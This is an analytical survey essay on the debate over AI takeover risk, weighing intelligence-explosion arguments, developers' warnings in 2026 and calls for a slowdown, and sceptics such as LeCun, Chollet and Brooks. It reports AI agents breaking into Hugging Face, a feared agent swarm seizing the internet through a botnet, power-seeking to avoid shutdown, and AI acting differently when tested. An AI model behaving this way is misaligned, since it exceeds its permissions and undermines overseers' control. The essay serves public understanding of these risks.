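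Ord adds that training time could limit the process Good described. The series of ever faster designers fits into two years only because each generation takes half as long as the one before. A long training run can now take three months or more. If no generation could take less than that, there would be at most four generations a year, however capable the designers were. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite in a finite time.

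Ord also observes that the economic models describe growth in the quantity of AI labour, not in its intelligence. They therefore leave Thorstad's last objection largely unanswered, since a million competent researchers do not make a superintelligence. This may matter less than it seems for the question of control. In the discussion of the *Summary*, a reader asks why growth has to continue for long if a few days of it could leave humans no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth. The reply is that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not a complete break in history. But the takeover argument requires only a machine that can defeat people, not one thousands of times more intelligent than they are.

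Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) conclude from a rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that today's feedback appears too weak for an explosion, though it seems to be strengthening. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are getting close. Thorstad wrote that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". That is hard to maintain now that so many leading researchers take a rapid explosion seriously, but he is still right that nobody has produced strong evidence that one will happen.

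### Losing control without a hostile machine

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could also lose influence slowly, without an intelligence explosion or a machine with strange goals, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Past tyrannies, they argue, still depended on people to work, fight and administer, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state that ran on machines would lack this limit. They also expect the shift to reinforce itself. If students believe that AI will soon read medical scans, fewer of them will train as radiologists, and the shortage will leave hospitals needing the AI. Employers must respect minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they hire people, but face few such obligations when they use software.

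In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises the scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects protest, political conflict and changes of direction, as with earlier technologies. He borrows a historian's image of invention as an open door that people can decline to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition and corporate lobbying to weaken this resistance.

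Both sides can cite history. Governments have restricted profitable technologies, although rivalry between countries makes this harder, as Vinge argued. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, and this upheaval might either stop or hasten the gradual loss of control.

Thorstad's objections do little to rule out this second route, because slow progress could lead to the same outcome, though it would give the opposition more time to organise.

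### Multiplying the premises

Two people who disagree only modestly about each of the five premises can still reach very different conclusions. In the illustration below, each person gives every premise the same probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Probability of each premise | Probability that all five are true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 59% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 50% | 3% |

Each person in this table differs from the next by only 20 percentage points on any premise. Yet the first thinks a takeover more likely than not, while the third puts the chance at about 3%. This may be why people who have read the same books can report such different values of p(doom).

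The phrase "assuming that the earlier ones are true" is essential because the premises are not independent. Thorstad shows that rapid growth supports the fifth premise by making it more likely that one system gets far ahead of all others and by making that system more powerful. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of rapid growth. She gives a machine an 80% chance of overcoming human resistance if growth is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slow, which averages out at 50%. If she multiplies the two overall figures, she gets a 25% chance that growth is rapid and the machine overcomes resistance. The correct figure is 50% times 80%, or 40%.

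Her calculation also omits other paths to a takeover. On her own figures, there is a further 10% chance (50% times 20%) that growth is slow and the machine would win anyway, so rapid growth makes a takeover easier but is not strictly necessary. The gradual route raises the probability further, since it bypasses most of the premises. The low number at the bottom of the table is therefore the probability of one path, and the probability of a takeover by any path must be at least as high.

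Dependence between the premises can also reduce the danger. If experiments convinced developers that their systems were likely to seek power, the developers would probably take more care, and governments might stop them from going further. Slow growth would give researchers more time to find and correct bad goals. Someone who begins to doubt the second premise should therefore also lower her estimates for the third and fifth, and her p(doom) may fall by much more than it would from her doubt about growth alone.

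## AI developers who warn about their own work

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were outside the AI industry, argued that an AI takeover was a danger. The industry paid them little attention at first, but within a few years some of their readers were founding its leading companies.

### From readers to founders

In August 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's newly published *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he compared building AI to "summoning the demon". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race. In February 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran a firm that invests in start-ups, also recommended Bostrom's book and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

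Unlike Hawking, Musk and Altman had the money and contacts to do more than warn. Google had bought DeepMind, the London AI company led by Demis Hassabis, in early 2014. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, someone other than Google should develop it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Yudkowsky's warnings helped to create both companies, which he now wants to stop. Altman later said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

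### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind carried authority because he had spent half a century developing the neural networks on which current AI depends. He had thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed this. He left Google in the spring of 2023, at 75, so that he could speak freely about the danger, though he did not accuse the company of recklessness.

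Hinton's main reason for concern was a difference between brains and computers. A person can pass on what they learn only slowly, by talking or writing. Thousands of copies of one AI model can each study different material and then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence. He also finds few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, apart from a baby and its mother. In 2025 he proposed giving machines something like a maternal instinct towards people, though nobody yet knows how to do that. In late 2024 he put the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10% to 20%.

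On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. The heads of the three leading AI companies had jointly acknowledged a danger that most of their industry had treated as fiction. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people with very different views could sign it, and it did not commit the companies to anything. Two months earlier Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the companies had gone on training them.

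### The warnings of 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei published a 38-page essay in January 2026 describing humanity as entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In June his company, Anthropic, argued in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might make it more likely that humans lose control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development.

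Employees of the leading AI companies made a similar request on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the industry, put the number at 1,324 a few days later and named Pachocki among the signatories. According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories reasoned that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.

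The employees who signed the open letter asked for the option to slow AI development, not for the slowdown itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country or worldwide may build AI above a specified level of capability. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could want that option as much as someone who puts it at 60%, so the signatures are weak evidence of how afraid the employees were. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, but spoke only of a need that might arise "at some point in the future".

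Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was much blunter when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and that his post passed 115 million views. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before.

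This time, senior colleagues who were staying agreed in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to worry more, though this is an insider's impression and nobody has published a count. NDTV reports that Hubinger also said the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about a superintelligence arising once AI improves itself.

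Four days after the resignation, Amodei himself called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

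Amodei proposed to start with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with the access of an employee, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Training would continue throughout. In 2023 Amodei had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

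Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, so Amodei wanted an exemption. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one, The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. Hassabis also backed a slower pace. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company could still use an unreleased model to help design its successor.

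The American and Chinese governments, whose cooperation mattered most, were unenthusiastic about the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

The warnings continued in November, when the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, out of 22 it had filmed. Several spoke of human extinction, as Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports in Czech. Palisade acknowledges that the twelve are not a representative sample. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented.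 The interviews show that serious researchers hold these fears but don't measure how common the fears are.

That month Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member who helped invent a main method for training chatbots, gave three public lectures. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He was speaking only for himself. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were alarmed by unreleased models and thought their executives were out of touch with the danger. It adds that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk there, so the entry is weaker evidence of belief than Hubinger's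 post.

### What the probabilities refer to

These developers' estimates concern different events, periods and conditions, but the press often presents them together as if the developers had all answered the same question.

| Person or group | Probability | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | None stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated |
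| Coxon | None ("could") | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None stated |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | "We all die" | None stated | None stated |
| Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

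The two estimates of about 50% describe different dangers. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives even odds that the development of smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. Christiano's figure is for a takeover, which some people might survive, and it applies only if developers take no special care. He hopes they will do better, so his overall estimate could be well below 50%, though he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

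Mixing up time periods can also distort an estimate. The Irish Times headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combines a figure like Hubinger's with a deadline like Coxon's. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about one percentage point a year, or about 4% over the first four years. If the danger comes from a superintelligence that does not exist yet, the risk in those early years would be even lower.

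Nanda calls his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. It is fairly ordinary among AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, published in September 2026, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18%. That question drew 1,489 answers, but only about a tenth of the people contacted took part in the survey, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

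Amodei (2026) now objects to putting a probability on AI disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he believes good choices can make it very small. He is right that a single number doesn't show this, but an AI developer could estimate the risk with and without a slowdown, just as a surgeon can give survival rates with and without an operation.

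### Why they keep building

To explain how he lived with his life's work, Hinton gave what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." In his 2015 email, Altman gave the same thought as a reason to start a company. AI developers now usually argue that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one company that abstains will not prevent it and will only give up its influence over how the others build it. If powerful AI is coming anyway, they say, it is better for the people in the lead to be those who take the danger seriously.

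Amodei accepts this reasoning and adds to it. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. On this view, people would also die if AI were not built. He also does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects a careful company to improve its rivals through what he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

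Individual employees face the narrower choice of whether to stay. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. A safety researcher can think this even if the company as a whole makes matters worse, because resigning would end the researcher's safety work while the company's other work continued. Jeffrey Ladish, the only one of Palisade's twelve who had worked at Anthropic, left that company because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

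### Whether a cautious leader fuels the race

Critics reply that each cautious company becomes one more competitor. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its approach to safety. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in the same year he called for a pause. All of them could sincerely regard themselves as the responsible ones. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) cites interviews with researchers who say the leading companies concentrate on racing while safety falls behind.

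The disagreement depends on whether a cautious company reduces the risk of catastrophe by joining the race more than it raises the risk by speeding the race up. Suppose the risk is 20% if a careless company reaches superintelligence first and 10% if a cautious one does. If the cautious company joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But its entry may also hurry everyone, leaving less time for safety work. If that raises the two risks to 28% and 14%, the overall risk becomes 21%, slightly higher than if the company had stayed out. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the company's founders are poorly placed to judge them impartially.

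Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that this record justifies the strategy. The best recent evidence for his view is Altman's promise to admit evaluators on the same day Anthropic did. However, admitting evaluators is easy for a company compared with slowing down, which could lose it customers and investors. The race to the top may work well for easy precautions but badly for the slowdown that Amodei now considers necessary.

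Some critics also dispute the premise that others will build it anyway. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that one of them could simply stop. The time gained by slowing down depends largely on how close the next competitor is. Alberto argues that two American companies dominate the field and that China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic could gain a good deal of time by slowing together, whatever others did later.

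Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent. The comparison fits a company that mainly wants to win the market. It fits less well for executives who believe that a rushed superintelligence might kill everyone, including them, since they would gain little from racing against a rival who had stopped. They lack confidence that the rival has stopped. Inspectors could supply that confidence, which makes the situation more hopeful, and Amodei says that embedded evaluators are meant to make such commitments verifiable.

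Some critics think a company would have no right to act on an argument of this kind, even if it were sound. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon accepts that the safety work at both companies is real, and that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. But he thinks private companies should not make such a decision alone. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by the senior colleagues who agreed with Coxon than by his resignation. Someone who takes a one in ten risk with other people's lives normally needs their permission, even if someone more reckless would otherwise take over.

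Amodei agrees that governments should have a say. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely.

His company's lobbying has made some sympathetic observers doubt how much control the company would give up. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, examines a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. To halt the training of a model, the US Commerce Secretary would have to prove to one particular court that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin finds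 it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would be enough.

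## Scientists and engineers who reject the takeover scenario

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now fear that machines could take control from people, but LeCun does not. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on badly designed test environments. In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

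LeCun and other technically trained sceptics reject the takeover scenario for several separate reasons. Some of their arguments imply that machines would not want to take control, while others imply only that a takeover is far off or would happen slowly.

### Where a wish to dominate would come from

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and this ability does not supply the goal. Animals try to survive because natural selection favoured those that did. Among humanity's primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals gain rank and have offspring, so people came to associate it with dominance. AI systems did not evolve this way and do not need a survival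 instinct, so Zador and LeCun conclude that the systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

They support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. The sexes differ greatly in this behaviour but presumably little in intelligence, so something else must explain it. Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. They add that people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

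This argument is a good answer to people who think a machine would become ambitious simply by becoming clever, but Bostrom and Omohundro expect a machine to seek power as a means to almost any goal. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) recounts the best-known illustration, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no survival instinct or wish to rule, but it gets rid of humans because they might switch it off.

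Zador and LeCun do not address this case. They could reply that a machine with a short, limited task has little reason to gather power, which Bostrom accepts. The danger would then depend on the tasks people give machines, and companies already want agents that can pursue long, open-ended ones. Zador and LeCun also assume that developers can set a machine's goals reliably, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

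A system can also acquire humanlike behaviour without evolving. LLMs learn from text by people who want to survive and often write about power, so they might reproduce some of this behaviour. Only experiments can show whether they do.

Zador and LeCun think armies will almost certainly use AI as a weapon, and they can imagine superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but they insist that the robots would remain under human command. Their argument concerns accidental takeover, so it does not apply to a machine that someone deliberately builds to seek power.

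### Language models and the physical world

LeCun also denies that current methods will produce a machine capable of taking over. In early 2025 he said that developers would not reach human-level AI just by making LLMs larger. Barfield reports that more than three quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence agreed that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

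In Seoul, LeCun said that outside mathematics and software development, today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. In his view, it does not understand the physical world well enough, and future robots will have to handle situations they were not trained for.

LeCun's alternative is to build AI around a world model, a program that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. A toddler who knows that a cup will fall if she pushes it off the table has something similar. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He founded it after twelve years at Meta and expects world models to overtake LLMs (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*).

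LeCun described the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In simplified form, the system estimates the present state of its surroundings, s, and considers a possible action, a. The world model, f, predicts the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

The system can predict where a series of actions would lead by applying the model repeatedly. A separate component, the cost function, gives each predicted outcome a number that is higher for worse outcomes. The system compares many series of actions and carries out the one with the lowest total.

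LeCun would build the limits into the cost function. Engineers would write some of the costs by hand and prevent the system from changing them. A kitchen robot might have a very high fixed cost for swinging a knife near a person. It would then reject any plan in which it expected to do so, even if it were the fastest way to prepare dinner. An ordinary LLM has no such check on its plans. LeCun says that fine-tuning it to withhold dangerous answers makes good behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

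His design partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, because engineers would write the most important goals themselves instead of hoping that training produced them. However, training would still produce the world model, and the cost function would be only as reliable as the system's ability to recognise people and predict harm. A system that searches thousands of plans for the one with the lowest score on that function is also likely to find any plan whose harm the engineers forgot to include in it. They could probably describe a knife wound well enough, but manipulation or a gradual loss of human influence would be much harder to define.

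The design also resembles the machine that worried Omohundro more than a chatbot does, because it has an explicit goal and searches for the best way to achieve it. If LeCun is right about world models, his own research could bring a takeover closer unless the built-in limits worked.

LeCun's view of LLMs has become harder to defend since 2025. The surveyed researchers answered before GPT-5 or Astra existed, and developers now do much more than enlarge their models. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that an LLM-based system can learn how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it, though these environments are simple games rather than kitchens or factories. LeCun's two exceptions also matter a great deal for takeover, because a machine that is good at software can help design its successor and break into computers without a robot body.

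Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Barfield that academics and company researchers may disagree because those who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies that use them. If so, neither the sceptical majority in an academic survey nor the near-consensus inside a company is a neutral measure of expert opinion.

### Learning safety as aviation did

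LeCun also claimed in Seoul that, with suitable standards, AI is safer to develop than jet aircraft. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a machine with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) that people who predict disaster often imagine today's world with a single superintelligence added to it. He compares this to the film *Bicentennial Man*, in which a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. Brooks argues that people would meet annoying machines long before murderous ones, and would change both the machines and their own surroundings in response.

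Engineers made flying safer partly by investigating crashes, but a crash leaves nearly everyone alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a successful takeover would leave no second chance. Brooks could answer that smaller failures would come first. Those failures would help engineers prevent a takeover only if they resembled one, and engineers may learn little from a machine too weak to escape about what it would do if it were stronger. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system might also behave differently when it could tell that someone was testing it.

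Gradual progress can also be fast. In the rapid acceleration that Chan and colleagues consider possible, progress might pass through every intermediate stage but leave governments little time to react to each.

The comparison with aviation also supports regulation. Airlines are safe partly because authorities can refuse to certify an aircraft or ground it after an accident. LeCun's claim depends on comparable standards for AI, which brings his position closer to Amodei's proposed law. But he opposes Amodei's slowdown and worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction.

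### Intelligence in a body and a culture

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google and later the creator of the ARC tests, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published that year by his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Chollet argues that intelligence develops through a body, an upbringing and a culture, and denies that it is a quantity inside the brain that an engineer could simply increase. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, because the brain is built for a body with hands and a moving head. Children who grow up without human company cannot later acquire language. Improving only the brain, he argues, is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole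 factory to produce more. He adds that if a superior brain brought proportionate power, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have taken over the world.

He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies with an example about coins. Suppose a program has seen M heads and N tails, and has no other information about the coin. A rule attributed to the mathematician Laplace gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

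(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 5/6. It learns the bias of any coin, and loses very little if the coin is fair. A person is more general still, because she can notice when heads and tails alternate, which the rule cannot. Some methods therefore work in far more situations than others, provided the world contains patterns, as the real one does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed to see Chollet use such a trivial theorem to draw conclusions about AI.

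Yudkowsky's answer about geniuses is also convincing. Human brains are nearly alike, so the differences between people are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. Someone who judged the limits of intelligence by the cleverest chimpanzee, for example, would not have predicted the Moon landings.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and played far better than any human. It had no body and did not need records of human games. But Go has exact rules, so a computer can play enormous numbers of games against itself. A scientist has to wait for experiments, and a drug trial takes months however intelligent the person or machine running it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people might dispute whether the Go result applies to general reasoning.

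Chollet's point about culture has lost some of its force because LLMs learn from a large part of what humanity has written, and so do not start out like a child alone in a forest.

He is more persuasive about bottlenecks. He argues that science, investment and manufacturing already improve themselves, but that obstacles elsewhere keep their progress roughly linear. Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially. It has, but only by a few per cent a year, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has not been accelerating recently, and blames bureaucracy. If the real cause is that good ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, AI researchers will face the same difficulty.

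Chollet believes that whole civilisations, not individual minds, create advanced technology, so one machine could not outdo everyone else. Yudkowsky thinks one excellent mind can defeat many lesser ones, a view supported by a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of chess players who coordinated online under the guidance of four strong players. The game also gives some reason to doubt that millions of AI researchers would achieve vastly more than thousands, since adding players helped so little. Yudkowsky attributes this to the slowness of human speech, a problem that copies of the same AI might avoid.

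Chollet has since suggested that intelligence has an upper limit. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball nears a perfect sphere. For this to count against the takeover scenario, he would also have to show that humans are already close to the limit. Even if they were, a machine that reasoned no better than a person could still think faster, copy itself and work without sleep.

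### The complexity of the brain

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Ray Kurzweil's forecast in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware. To write that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or invent an equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought each of these unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning step by step.

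Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to hold back neuroscience. According to a passage in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because even a perfect scan would not show how the brain's parts behave. Allen and Greaves also saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially.

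Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011). He complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, since the article cited only an essay from 2001. More substantially, he argued that the complexity of the brain's design is limited because the human genome, which contains the instructions for building it, compresses to about 50 million bytes. The brain must therefore repeat the same patterns many times. The genome's size does limit how complicated the initial design can be, but a short set of instructions can produce something that takes scientists a very long time to understand.

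*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) objected that people can simulate a system without understanding it. AI developers have since avoided the problem in a different way. They have trained programs that can write, reason and prove theorems, even though the developers have no detailed theory of the brain and do not fully understand the programs. Allen and Greaves could still be right that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045, if "human-level" means matching people at everything. But a lack of understanding has been much less of an obstacle than they expected, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a large part of the danger.

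### How forecasts go wrong

Brooks looks for mistakes in how people think about technology, such as assuming that a trend will continue. His example is the iPod. A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003 and 160 in 2007. If storage had kept doubling every year, an iPod in 2017 would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPhone that year had 256, because nobody needed to carry much more music. Brooks warns that progress in AI could also stop following its recent trend, either at a physical limit or when further improvement is no longer worthwhile.

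Another mistake is to treat a future machine as magic. Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who could not have guessed that it needs recharging and might have wondered whether it could turn lead into gold. Similarly, people who do not know how an AGI would work can credit it with any power they like, and nobody can prove them wrong. This is a fair criticism of Vinge's claim that an imprisoned superintelligence would surely talk its way out. It applies much less to Carlsmith, whose version of the argument does not assume that machines have extraordinary powers.

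Brooks also warns against judging a machine's general competence from one performance. If a person recognises a photograph of people playing Frisbee, we can safely assume she also knows roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee and that nobody can eat one. Brooks wrote that image-labelling programs had "no chance" of answering questions about such things. Current systems answer them easily, so his example is out of date, but his advice is still useful because AI abilities remain uneven.

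His remarks about the speed of change are his most direct argument against a sudden seizure of power. Factories still rely on controllers that imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s, and altering one production process can take consultants weeks. The US Air Force expects to fly B-52 bombers built in the early 1960s until at least 2040. To run the world's industry, a machine would have to deal with this old equipment or persuade people to do it. However, software spreads much faster, and an AI system could do great damage through computers that are already connected.

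None of these mistakes shows by itself that a particular forecast is wrong. People can also underestimate technology, and Brooks acknowledges that AI's long-term prospects are probably better than most people think. He quotes Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and admits that he should perhaps be wary of it himself.

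### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had landed on Mars yet, so planning for overpopulation there would take effort away from real problems.

By comparing the danger to overpopulation on Mars, Ng concedes that it might one day be real, since people could eventually settle and fill the planet. His claim is about when to start work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies are spending enormous sums to build human-level AI, whereas nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a similar point about uncertain dates, saying that people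 would spend some time preparing if there were even a chance of aliens arriving by 2030.

Most of the technical arguments leave the same possibility open.

| Argument | What it would rule out, if correct | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Machines have no evolved drive to dominate | Power-seeking for its own sake | Power-seeking as a means to another goal |
| LLMs do not understand the physical world | Takeover by LLMs alone | Takeover by a later kind of AI |
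| Engineers can build in limits | Takeover by machines with effective limits | Takeover by machines whose makers omit them or get them wrong |
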